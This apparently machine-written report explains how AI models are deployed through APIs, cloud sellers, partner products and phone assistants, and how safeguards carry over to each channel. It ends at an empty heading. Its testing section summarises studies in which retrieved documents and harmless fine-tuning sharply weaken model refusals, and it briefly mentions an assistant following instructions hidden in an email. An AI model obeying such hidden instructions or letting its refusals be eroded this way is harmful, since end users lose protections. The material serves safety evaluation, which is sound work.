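# Offering AI models through APIs, partner products and built-in assistants: how risk changes and who is responsible for safety

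## How a model reaches users outside its developer's own product

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The company that trained it, its developer, can offer it in its own chat product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. It can also let other companies build the model into their products. A bank's help desk, a homework app and a phone's assistant may all depend on a model that another company trained. A company that builds on another developer's model is an integrator, and the person who types or speaks the question is the end user.

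A channel is any route by which a model gets from its developer to end users, and the differences between channels matter for safety. People misuse models, for example for fraud or harassment, and models also fail when nobody intends harm, for example by giving wrong advice about a medicine. The likelihood of these problems, and how soon someone notices them, depend partly on the model and partly on who instructs it, who uses it and who monitors it. The developer controls most of this in its own product but shares control with other companies in other channels.

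### The parts of an AI product

Most channels use an application programming interface (API), through which another company's software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. When someone types a question into a pharmacy's app, for example, the app adds its own material, sends everything to the computers that run the model and displays the reply. OpenAI (2020) introduced its first API as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface, in contrast to AI systems that serve a single use. Many customers pay by use, measured in tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

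The simplest way for the integrator to shape the answers is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the end user's messages. The pharmacy might tell the model to discuss only medicines, to keep answers short and to send anyone who describes an overdose to the emergency services. End users normally do not see these instructions. The model is trained to follow them, but nothing strictly enforces them, so a persistent user can sometimes get the model to break them.

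A company can also fine-tune a model by training it further on the company's own examples, which changes the model itself. OpenAI's 2020 API already let customers do this. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, warns that such training can worsen the dangers in the original model as well as reduce them.

Retrieval does not change the model. The app searches a collection of documents, such as medicine leaflets, and adds the relevant passages to the request for the model to use. A content filter is a separate program that checks incoming requests or outgoing answers and blocks those that break a rule. Several companies along the route may each run a filter with different rules.

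### One question through five channels

Suppose a woman wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The table shows the usual arrangement for each channel she might use to ask, though contracts vary.

| Channel | Who writes the system prompt | Whose servers run the model | Who holds her account | Who can read the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | The developer | The developer's, owned or rented | The developer | The developer |
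| Direct API | The integrator | The developer's, owned or rented | The integrator | The integrator; the developer, within its contract |
| Cloud seller | The integrator | Usually the cloud seller's | The integrator | The integrator; the cloud seller, within its contract; the developer only if the terms provide for it |
| Partner's branded product | The partner, sometimes with the developer's advice | The developer's, a cloud company's or the partner's | The partner | The partner; the others as the deal provides |
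| Assistant in an operating system | The operating-system company, and the developer for requests that go on to its service | Her own device, the operating-system company's servers or the developer's | The operating-system company; the developer too if she signs in | Depends on where the request goes |

In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the company that developed the model also runs the product, so it can link a user's question to their earlier ones, change the warning beside the answer and suspend their account.

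When a user asks a question in a pharmacy's app that uses the developer's API directly, the developer receives the question along with the pharmacy's instructions and passages from a leaflet. The developer knows the pharmacy as a customer but usually does not know who the user is. It also cannot see the app's screen, and the request may not reveal that the app displays "checked by our pharmacists" above every answer.

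The pharmacy may prefer to get the same model from a cloud seller, a cloud company that offers another company's model to its own customers. The cloud seller and the pharmacy are then both between the developer and the woman with the question. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude this way. Customers buy through their existing cloud accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

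A partner's branded product can look just like the pharmacy's app from the outside, but the developer and partner negotiate terms specifically for that one large product, sometimes including a licence to the underlying technology. A well-known example is Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 search assistant, which used an OpenAI model.

When she asks her phone instead, the maker of the operating system decides whether the question goes to a small model on the device, the maker's own servers or an outside developer. Apple offers ChatGPT inside Apple Intelligence, the AI features of its devices. That partnership was still running in September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, notes in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) that assistants of this kind can also draw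 on personal context. The model might then receive a list of her medicines from another app, even though she never typed it.

The table's last column should be read with caution. The company that runs the model must process the text to compute an answer, but its contract determines whether it keeps a copy, for how long, and which employees may open it. Under zero data retention, it keeps no copy after processing, apart from stated exceptions.

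Some newer arrangements do not fit a single row. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets people use their own ChatGPT allowance inside another company's app, such as the note-taking service Notion. The Chinese technology writer 赛博禅心 counted 16 partners at the launch (*OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026). The partner still designs the product, but OpenAI holds an account for the end user, whom it would not know through an ordinary API.

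### From a private beta to a main line of business

OpenAI opened its API on June 11, 2020, as a private beta with models from its GPT-3 family. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists a mixed group of companies that had already piloted it, including the companion chatbot Replika, the legal-research firm Casetext, the study app Quizlet and the forum Reddit.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The income would pay for research. The models were too large and costly for most smaller companies to run themselves. And a company that keeps the model on its own servers can respond to misuse by narrowing or ending access, which it cannot do once others have copies. OpenAI also reviewed every proposed application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and how the applicant planned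 to deal with misuse.

A different channel followed within months, when OpenAI (2020) announced on September 22 that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services. By then the API had drawn tens of thousands of applications.

API use has grown very fast since then. Chief executive Sam Altman recalled in a 2025 talk, transcribed by Coconote, that OpenAI's API processed about 300 million tokens a minute in 2023. By October 2025 the figure was 6 billion, twenty times as much, and OpenAI (2025) reported that 4 million developers had built with its technology. (OpenAI calls anyone who builds on its models a "developer"; this report calls most of them integrators.) In its results of October 28, 2026, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), Google reported that the APIs for its own models were processing nearly 32 billion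 tokens a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

The best evidence on sales through cloud companies comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of the company's first public share sale. Hindustan Times reports from the filing that these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.29 billion half-year total given in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Anthropic also had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year before.

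The developers' own products also have a great many users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its September conference, reports 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, and Google claims a billion for its Gemini app. No such count exists for people who use the models through APIs. Tokens measure text, and a program that works through a large body of code can use more of them in an afternoon than a person chatting does in a month. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so Google's total and OpenAI's year-old one cannot be used to rank the two businesses. The figures do show that channels outside the developer's own product carry a great deal of use, and Anthropic gets close to half its income through cloud sellers alone.

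### Why a safety case may fail in another channel

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. It divides that claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each. Partnership on AI recommends that developers of the most advanced models write one at the planning stage to explain why the model is safe enough to develop. Releasing the model calls for a further argument, because its safety then also depends on the users, the interface and the monitoring.

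A developer might claim that its chat product is unlikely to cause serious harm through wrong advice about medicines. The claim rests partly on test results, such as the model rarely erring on several thousand medical questions, and partly on the circumstances of use. Most users are adults in fair health, the screen shows the whole answer with a warning beneath it, and staff who learn of a bad answer can correct the product within a day. If the same model is put into a voice assistant for care homes, the test results are still true, but it no longer follows that serious harm is unlikely. The listeners are frail and take many medicines at once, the device reads out two sentences and drops the warning, and complaints go to the care-home company, which may not pass them on.

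More testing before release narrows this gap but doesn't close it. In a response to a public consultation, quoted by NTIA, the research group ARC said it was not enough to test for dangerous behaviour only under the terms of the intended deployment. It wanted testers to attack the model with fine-tuning and other widely available tools as well. A developer would then learn more about what integrators could do to the model, but still wouldn't know which product somebody will build next year. NTIA concluded that checks before deployment cannot catch some risks.

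### What a new channel changes

A new channel can bring more people to the model, reduce how much the developer can see of what happens, and involve more companies in decisions. These changes call for different measures, so it helps to consider them separately.

When a new channel brings a model more users and gives its developer less visibility into their use, the two effects on harm multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 100,000 of a model's answers about medicines is dangerously wrong. The developer's own product handles a million such questions a day, and its checks catch nine in ten of the dangerous answers before they do harm, so one of the ten produced each day gets through. A new channel then brings the same model ten million such questions a day, but the developer sees less there and the checks catch only half of the dangerous answers, so 50 of the 100 produced each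 day get through. This is 50 times as many as in the developer's own product, with a factor of ten due to greater reach and a factor of five due to poorer visibility.

The number of users a channel adds and how much the developer can observe of their use can vary independently. A button on millions of phones that opens the developer's own chat app adds many users, whom the developer can observe as well as any others. A trial with two hundred doctors in a hospital that does not share its records with the developer adds very few users, but the developer sees almost nothing of how they use the model.

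Involving more decision-makers can change the error rate. Neumann and Singh's 2026 conference paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, points out that each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. In the paper's hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A company database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service interprets the combination as a mental-health crisis, a model from another source writes a therapeutic reply, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. It is plausible that every part may pass its own test while the combination does harm.

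The companies' interests may also diverge. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic describes its cloud sellers in its filing as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models. Companies in that position have commercial reasons to limit what they tell each other, and some of what they withhold may be relevant to safety.

### How a channel can lower the risk

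The developer's own product is not necessarily the safest place for a model. A general chat product accepts almost any request from almost anyone, and in 2020 OpenAI already regarded open-endedness as a main source of danger. It judged applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts "especially susceptible to misuse". It recommended constraints such as limits on topic and length, output filters, restrictions on who may use the product, and human review of the results. Limits on topic and length would, for example, make a pharmacy assistant that answers only about medicines, in eighty words, of little use for generating spam.

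An integrator may also know its users much better than the developer can. A hospital, for example, can limit access to the doctors it employs and require them to use their own names. Partnership on AI lists identity or eligibility checks among the baseline safeguards for models behind an API, along with limits on the number of requests. These checks help less when they cover only the integrator, because verifying a pharmacy gives the developer no information about the pharmacy's customers.

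Pharmacists also know which innocent-looking questions suggest an overdose, and they can write test questions that an AI company's staff would not think of. For this reason, NTIA wanted developers to tell integrators what the model is meant for, and integrators to report back on their changes and on the actual effects.

OpenAI and NTIA reasoned about risk here but did not measure how much any constraint reduces it. The benefit lasts only as long as the integrator keeps the constraint in place. If the pharmacy decides to let its assistant chat about anything, the developer's only notice may be a few changed lines in a system prompt, and under some contracts it will not see even those.

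## Listing which safeguards go with the model

A developer that plans to open a new channel needs an inventory of safeguards, which lists everything that protects people in its own product and what happens to each item in the new channel. Some safeguards go with the model, some have to come from the integrator, and some are lost because nobody in the new channel can provide them. What happens to a safeguard depends largely on where it is implemented. Refusals trained into the model are present wherever it runs, but an on-screen warning is part of the developer's app, which the new channel does not use.

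Developers can also use the inventory to write much of the documentation that Partnership on AI asks them to give integrators. An integrator such as a pharmacy needs this information because it can't rebuild a safeguard it doesn't know about.

### Where each safeguard sits

Trained refusals are the most portable safeguard because they are part of the model itself. During training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Fine-tuning may still weaken this behaviour, and an integrator's system prompt may shift it, so the changed model needs its own tests.

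The developer's system prompt is easy to confuse with the model's trained behaviour. In its own chat product, the developer may instruct the model to respond gently to someone in distress or to suggest seeing a doctor in answer to medical questions. API requests do not include those instructions. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps and notes that they do not apply to its API. A pharmacy that tries out the chat app and then builds on the API may find that its own assistant behaves less carefully than the app did.

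Content filters run on servers, so they depend on which company operates the model and what it has agreed to check. Age checks, warnings and crisis messages depend on the user's account and the app's interface. If a woman writes in the model developer's own app that she has swallowed a whole packet of tablets, the app can show a helpline number above the reply, whatever the model writes. A pharmacy that uses the model in its own product has to design that message, find the right number for each country and decide what makes it appear.

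Most channels have rate limits, but the limits may apply to different parties. A chat product can limit how many messages each person sends. An API limit normally applies to the integrator, whose traffic may come from 100,000 people, so one abusive user goes unnoticed in the total unless the integrator also limits each person.

Account history is the record of a user's past requests and any warnings they received. Human review requires a stored conversation and an employee with permission to open it.

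The table gives the starting assumption for each safeguard, which a contract can change.

| Safeguard | Developer's own chat product | Direct API | Cloud seller | Partner's branded product | Assistant in an operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Go with the model | Go with the model | Go with the model, but further training may weaken them | Go with an outside developer's model; the operating-system company trains its own models |
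| Developer's system prompt | Present | Lost; the integrator writes its own | Lost; the integrator writes its own | Lost unless the deal includes it | Depends on who answers the request |
| Input and output filters | Present | The developer may keep some; the integrator adds others | Usually the cloud seller's; the integrator may add others | Whichever company the deal names | The company that runs the model |
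| Age checks | Present if the developer built them | Integrator must rebuild | Integrator must rebuild | Partner must rebuild | Operating-system company must rebuild |
| Warnings and crisis messages on screen | Present | Integrator must rebuild | Integrator must rebuild | Partner must rebuild | Operating-system company must rebuild |
| Rate limits | For each person | For each integrator; the integrator must add limits for each person | For each cloud customer; the integrator must add limits for each person | Partner must add limits for each person | Mostly up to the operating-system company |
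| Account history | Developer holds it | Lost to the developer; the integrator can rebuild it | Lost to the developer; the integrator can rebuild it | Partner can rebuild it | Lost to an outside developer unless the user signs in |
| Human review | Developer's staff | Developer's staff, within the contract; the integrator can add its own | Depends on the cloud seller's terms | Depends on the deal | Lost where no company keeps the conversation |

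A single cell may cover several measures. In Neumann and Singh's example, a content-moderation service looks like one component to an outside auditor, but the company running it sees a model, further filters, review queues and customer-specific settings. If an inventory records only "content filter: yes", readers can't tell which of these the new channel includes.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other, much like the parts of the workplace chatbot that Neumann and Singh describe. The model might write the woman with the tablets a good reply that names the dangerous dose and urges her to call a poisons line. A strict self-harm filter could then delete the whole reply because it mentions an overdose, leaving her with an empty screen.

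### Who runs the filters at a cloud seller

In this channel the cloud seller normally runs the model, so it is well placed to filter the text. The developer's own filters apply only if the two companies agree to install them there.

Customers can usually change the filters, but how much they can change depends on the seller. In 2025, Microsoft by default filtered both requests to the OpenAI models it sold and the models' answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Customers could adjust how severe a text had to be before a filter blocked it, but they needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Amazon offered optional filters, called Guardrails, that customers could set up and apply to the models they used. Google let cloud customers adjust or turn off several filters on its own Gemini models, but they could not change its block on child sexual abuse material. Cloud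 companies revise these settings often, so anyone drawing up an inventory should check the current documentation and the customer's actual configuration.

A pharmacy that builds a tool for its own pharmacists may sensibly raise the threshold of the self-harm filter, because ordinary questions about overdoses set it off. The danger is that a programmer later copies that configuration into an app for the public. The app would then have the looser filter, even though the model, the cloud seller and the filter's name are all unchanged.

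The entry for a filter should record what it checks, its current setting, who may change that setting and whom they must tell when they do. It should also record what happens when the filter fails, since some products will then let text through unchecked and others will block everything. Who keeps the logs at a cloud seller and who may read them are separate questions about detecting misuse.

### ChatGPT inside Apple Intelligence

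Apple's assistant Siri can pass a question to ChatGPT through what Apple calls an extension. Apple added the extension to Siri in December 2024, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026). The extension also works in Writing Tools, which drafts and edits text, and, on many devices, in visual intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees.

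Apple's ChatGPT extension is off until the user enables it. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, a user who says "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem" sends the request straight to ChatGPT. If she does not name ChatGPT, Siri checks whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and asks her before sending anything. She can turn off this confirmation.

Apple has since made this step stricter for some users. iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's operating system, introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that is still in beta. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, people who use Siri AI must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before sending it a prompt, photo or file, and they cannot turn off the confirmation. People on the older Siri can turn it off, but Siri still asks before it sends photos or files.

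Once the user agrees, ChatGPT receives her request and any attachments, along with her time zone, country, device type, language and the feature she is using. Apple hides her IP address (the number that identifies her internet connection) and shares a general location instead. Apple says its purposes for sharing that location include preventing fraud and complying with the law.

If she has not signed in to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives nothing tied to her Apple Account. Apple's terms require OpenAI to use her request only to fulfil it, not to keep the request or the answer unless the law requires it, and not to train models on either. If she signs in, her ChatGPT settings and OpenAI's privacy policy apply, so OpenAI may log her requests, attachments and history and use them for training. She can opt out of training in her ChatGPT settings, as OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT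 through Apple's integrations* explains.

The inventory gives a mixed result for use without an account. The model's trained refusals still apply, because an OpenAI model writes the answer. OpenAI can also check each request as it arrives. OpenAI says its purpose is to give the user "a safe response" and comply with the law, which is slightly broader than Apple's wording. Neither company specifies on its page which filters run.

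Many of the other safeguards depend on Apple. Siri presents the answer, so users would see a helpline panel like one built into the ChatGPT app only if Apple provided it. Without an account, OpenAI has no date of birth and no earlier conversations from which to estimate a user's age. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* describes Screen Time restrictions that let a parent turn Siri off, but this is much blunter than an age check. Apple also collects the number and approximate size of requests to run the service and prevent fraud, so it is better placed than OpenAI to notice unusual volume.

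Apple may hold more of the conversation than its partner does. Its general Siri terms, which date from February 2026, before Siri AI, allow it to keep transcripts for up to two years and have a sample reviewed. Apple says it does this to develop and improve products such as Siri, dictation and search. It stores the transcripts under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's Apple Account. A reviewer who comes across a troubling request therefore can't use the identifier to find what the same person asked last week.

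Users can report a problem with the extension to Apple through a form called Report a Concern, and they choose separately whether to share the details with OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore never learn of a harmful answer from its own model.

The extension was still available in late 2026, and OpenAI's setup instructions cover both iOS 27 and the version before it. But its commercial results disappointed OpenAI, according to court documents from a separate dispute with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. MacRumors points to the several steps users had to complete first. A consent step like this protects privacy but also reduces how many people the channel reaches.

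Apple and OpenAI are now suing each other. Últimas Noticias' *OpenAI contrademanda a Apple y la acusa de robarle secretos* reports that Apple sued in July 2026 over alleged theft of hardware secrets and that OpenAI countersued on November 27. The court has scheduled the trial of Apple's claims for July 2027. The case does not concern the extension, but anyone compiling an inventory that relies on the two companies sharing reports of harm should take it into account.

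### The models behind Siri

Siri's own answers come from a different arrangement. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). Apple's own documents indicate that Siri does not run Gemini, Google's family of models, in the way a pharmacy's app might run Claude.

In June 2026, Apple presented five models that it describes as custom-built in collaboration with Google. Two run on the device, and three run on servers under a system called Private Cloud Compute. One of the server models makes and edits images. Apple built four of the five models for its own chips, but the most capable one, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. It handles complex reasoning and tasks that use other software.

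The first row of the inventory depends on how much of Gemini these models contain. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Amar Subramanya, an Apple vice-president, said the company trained the first four on its own data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. Refining one model with another's outputs is known as distillation. The refined model may pick up some of the other model's refusals if the examples include them, but nothing guarantees this.

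The largest model may be closer to Gemini. Bloomberg reported that Apple derived it from a specialised version of Gemini, which Apple licenses for about $1 billion a year, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told the press that Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because Apple's model could derive from a version of Gemini that Google doesn't offer to its customers. Either way, tests of the public Gemini models do not show how Siri will respond.

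Apple therefore takes on most of the developer's safety work. It lists training in several languages, separate filter models for different languages, and attempts by native speakers to provoke bad answers. The list doesn't show how well these safeguards work. Apple's June announcement reports how often people preferred the new models' answers, but not how often the models refuse dangerous requests or the filters miss them.

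Apple's safeguards are meant to limit what Google can see when requests run on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software, even on those machines. An iPhone will send a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has approved. According to InfoQ (2026), the phone encrypts the request so that only the protected part of the server can open it, and the server encrypts the answer before sending it back. The server is supposed to keep nothing after answering.

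The design also aims to prevent anyone with special access, including data centre staff, from looking inside the machines while the model is running. Apple keeps a record of every Google machine in the system. It can add entries, but nobody can change earlier ones without being detected. At least two independent suppliers must vouch for the software in any part that could leak personal data. If this works, Google can presumably tell that its machines are busy, but it cannot read the request or learn who sent it.

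Much of the evidence comes from the companies with an interest in the answer. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), written by two Google engineering leaders, confirms that the companies built the platform together, but it is not independent verification. Scientific American judged in June that people would largely have to take Apple's word for the security of the Google part until outsiders could inspect it. Apple wrote that the system would gradually reach its full set of protections during the summer. It promised to publish the software for inspection and to give researchers access to working machines, and InfoQ reported that an updated security guide would follow later in 2026. Anyone assessing the arrangement should ask for that guide and for the results of any outside inspection.

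Siri AI launched publicly with iOS 27 as a beta with a waiting list, on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*. Apple repeated in its privacy terms of September 14 that Private Cloud Compute does not store requests or make them accessible to Apple. Those terms cover the cloud system, so given the older rules on Siri transcripts, it remains to be checked whether Apple keeps any transcript of a Siri AI conversation outside that system.

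9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) describes a prompt in Apple's iWork and Freeform apps that asks for consent before certain drawing features send data to Google Cloud. An inventory should not list this prompt as a safeguard for Siri without evidence that Siri shows it too.

Apple may eventually open Siri to more outside models. A developer known as pdfu found unused code in Apple's 2026 systems that could let Claude act as an extension, and also got Siri to work with an OpenAI model instead of Apple's. Laurence reports in *Et si iOS 27 permettait de remplacer Siri AI par Claude* that the OpenAI model received Siri's instructions and a list of actions it could request. Apple offered neither option to the public in September. If it did offer them, one company would supply the trained refusals and another would supply the instructions and access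 to the phone, so the inventory would need a new column.

### Privacy and the detection of repeated misuse

The Apple arrangements show that one design decision can add a privacy safeguard and remove a safety safeguard. The table compares what the company running the model can learn.

| | ChatGPT extension without an account | ChatGPT extension with an account | Siri's models on Private Cloud Compute |
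|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | OpenAI | OpenAI | Apple, on its own servers or in Google Cloud |
| What identifies the user | A general location, but no account or IP address | Her ChatGPT account | Nothing linked to her Apple Account |
| What the company may keep | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Requests, attachments and history, depending on her settings | The request's approximate size, the feature and the time taken, without the content |
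| Whether it can connect two requests made weeks apart | No | Yes, if it has kept them | No |

The argument for privacy is strong in this channel. Siri AI can draw on messages, emails and photos, so a record of requests could reveal far more than the questions people asked. Criminals can steal the record, a court can order the company to hand it over, and the company may later find new uses for it. Nearly all the people in it will have done nothing wrong. Some may ask about an illness or an abusive partner only because they believe nobody keeps the question.

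The argument for safety starts with how little a single request often reveals. An invented example shows how much account history can add. Suppose ten million people each send ten harmless requests a day, while another hundred people each send ten harmful ones. A filter catches half of the harmful requests and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones. It produces about 100,500 flags a day, of which only 500 are correct. No team could read them all, and blocking the sender of every flagged request would mean acting on about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one.

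If users have accounts, the company can look for people who set off the filter at least three times in a day. About 95 of the hundred misusers would do so, but only about one innocent person would if wrong flags were random. The company would then have fewer than a hundred people to review instead of 100,500 flags, and nearly all of them would be misusers.

Real figures would be less clear-cut. Wrong flags are not random, because a nurse who asks about overdoses all day will set off the filter repeatedly, and determined misusers can open several accounts. Even so, the example shows that losing account history is serious because it makes the same filter's warnings much harder to use.

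The loss matters most when harm builds up over time. Somebody might ask for a dangerous procedure in twenty innocent-looking pieces, or a teenager's messages might grow more desperate over several weeks. Filters on single requests may miss both. Suspending accounts also becomes less effective. If OpenAI closed someone's ChatGPT account, they could still turn on Apple's extension without an account, and OpenAI could not recognise them from the data Apple sends.

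A developer can still make a safety case for a channel like this by showing that the checks on each request are good enough on their own, or that the model on offer can do less harm. The case cannot depend on catching repeat offenders. The extension already does something like the second, since OpenAI reserves its more powerful models for people who connect an account. OpenAI presents this as a benefit of signing in, and the motive may be purely commercial, but the least visible users still get the less capable models. That is a sensible rule for any channel where the developer sees little of its users.

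The privacy design also lets users keep some evidence. Apple lets people switch on a report of the requests that leave their device for Private Cloud Compute or an extension, and export it as a file. A person who received a harmful answer could attach that file to a complaint. The report will not help with users who want to hide what they are doing.

For everyday questions, the privacy protection seems worth having even though it makes repeated misuse harder to notice, provided that the checks on single requests have done well in tests. As models become more capable of serious harm, or when the product is meant for people who are likely to be in crisis, the developer should either find another way to notice repeated misuse or keep its strongest models out of the channel.

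### Common mistakes in the inventory

The most basic mistake is to attribute to the model a safeguard that exists only in the developer's own app. This is easy to do because employees test the app every day and think of its behaviour as the model's. A developer may report that its model directs people in crisis to a helpline, when the app displays the number and the model only responds sympathetically. The simplest check is to send the same twenty messages through the app and directly through the API, and compare what a user would see.

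Two companies can also list the same safeguard when neither runs it. The developer might list answer filtering because it assumes the cloud seller does it, while the pharmacy lists it because it assumes the developer does. Each entry in the inventory should therefore name the company that operates the safeguard, and someone at that company should confirm that it does.

Privacy measures can also be mistaken for protection against other harms. A hidden IP address, encryption and a consent screen protect the user from the companies involved, but they do little to protect her from a bad answer or to stop her from harming other people. Scientific American notes that encryption cannot stop an assistant like Siri from misusing the access it already has. If the assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, encryption will not prevent the resulting mistake.

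Brand names also mislead people. "Built with Gemini" suggests that Google's safeguards come with the product, but Apple trains and filters its own models. A channel with two modes needs a separate entry for each. The ChatGPT extension, for example, has account history only when the user is signed in.

An inventory also goes out of date, sometimes without any change to the model. When Apple introduced Siri AI, it stopped letting users turn off the confirmation step before a request goes to ChatGPT. This strengthened the safeguard, but a later update could weaken it. The developer should recheck the safeguards whenever the partner changes its interface, filter settings or sign-in rules.

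## Testing the model in the form a partner will run

An inventory lists the safeguards a channel should have, but testing is needed to show whether they work together. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that most safety tests examine a model on its own. The pharmacy's assistant also has a system prompt, passages from medicine leaflets and perhaps some fine-tuning, and it may run on a cloud seller's machines. Any of these can change how the model responds to a dangerous request, so good results for the model alone don't show that the assistant is safe.

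### System prompts

A system prompt that limits the pharmacy's assistant to medicines should make it refuse many bad requests, but one that tells it to always give a direct answer may make it refuse too rarely. Goh and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which small changes to a system prompt or its length weakened a model's safety.

A team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency tested two chatbots before they opened to the public. It collected 1,600 basic test prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. The two chatbots responded in notably different ways, which the team attributes to their configuration and context. The pilot can't show how much of the difference came from the system prompts, because the chatbots also differed in purpose and in other ways. An integrator can measure the system prompt's effect on its own product by sending the same questions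 twice and changing only that prompt.

### Retrieved documents

Adding retrieved documents to a request, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can make a model less safe even when the documents are reliable. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used another model to judge whether each answer was safe. Eight of the eleven gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

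Harmful documents explain only part of the rise. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, but several models did much worse with those sets than with no documents.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
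| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Some answers misused harmless material. In one case, a model used an article on how to counter climate-change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Other answers added dangerous details that the model had learned in training but did not give when it had no documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly to summarising documents, though they did not establish the cause. They also found that attacks that worked on a model without documents tended to fail once the request included them, so testers need to design new attacks for the product.

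Gemma's low figures are misleading because some of its apparent safety came from inability. The model was poor at using documents, and it refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test.

A follow-up by Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested the possible causes separately. It put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not, and with random harmless documents. Documents containing the answer reduced safety the most. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% with them, and for Qwen-2.5-7B the figure rose from 15.9% to 82.9%. Documents that were on topic but lacked the answer left Qwen clearly less safe than it was without documents, but three of the five models were about as safe as they were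 without documents, or safer. The random documents produced the safest answers.

The two studies therefore disagree about how much safe documents reduce a model's safety, but both find that documents containing the dangerous answer make models much less safe. This matters to the pharmacy because its leaflets are full of exact doses and interactions. The pharmacy also can't choose a model using only safety scores measured without documents, because Qwen was the third safest of the five models on that measure but the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

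### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are ordinary and harmless, although harmful examples weakened them more.

Later work suggests that the effect can be large. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested two versions of Llama 3 that had received extra safety training and resisted every attack in the test. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, 59.6% of the attacks succeeded against one version and 85.7% against the other. Another dataset and another family of models showed the same trend. The models' usefulness fell much less than their safety, so an integrator that checks only whether its assistant still does its job could easily miss the problem. The experiment retrained all of the models' parameters, whereas a developer's own fine-tuning service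 may impose more restrictions or checks.

Other studies have found less consistent effects. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning can appear to lower or raise safety depending on the test questions and on who or what judges the answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues also found that trivial changes to the training setup produced surprisingly different safety results. One good score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of safety, and testers should repeat both the training and the test.

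The form of the test questions also matters, because a model fine-tuned to answer only yes or no may produce nonsense when a standard safety test asks for a paragraph, and a judge could mistake the nonsense for a safe answer. If the pharmacy trains its model to say whether two medicines are safe to take together, it should test the model on dangerous pairs and count how often it wrongly answers yes.

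### Long conversations

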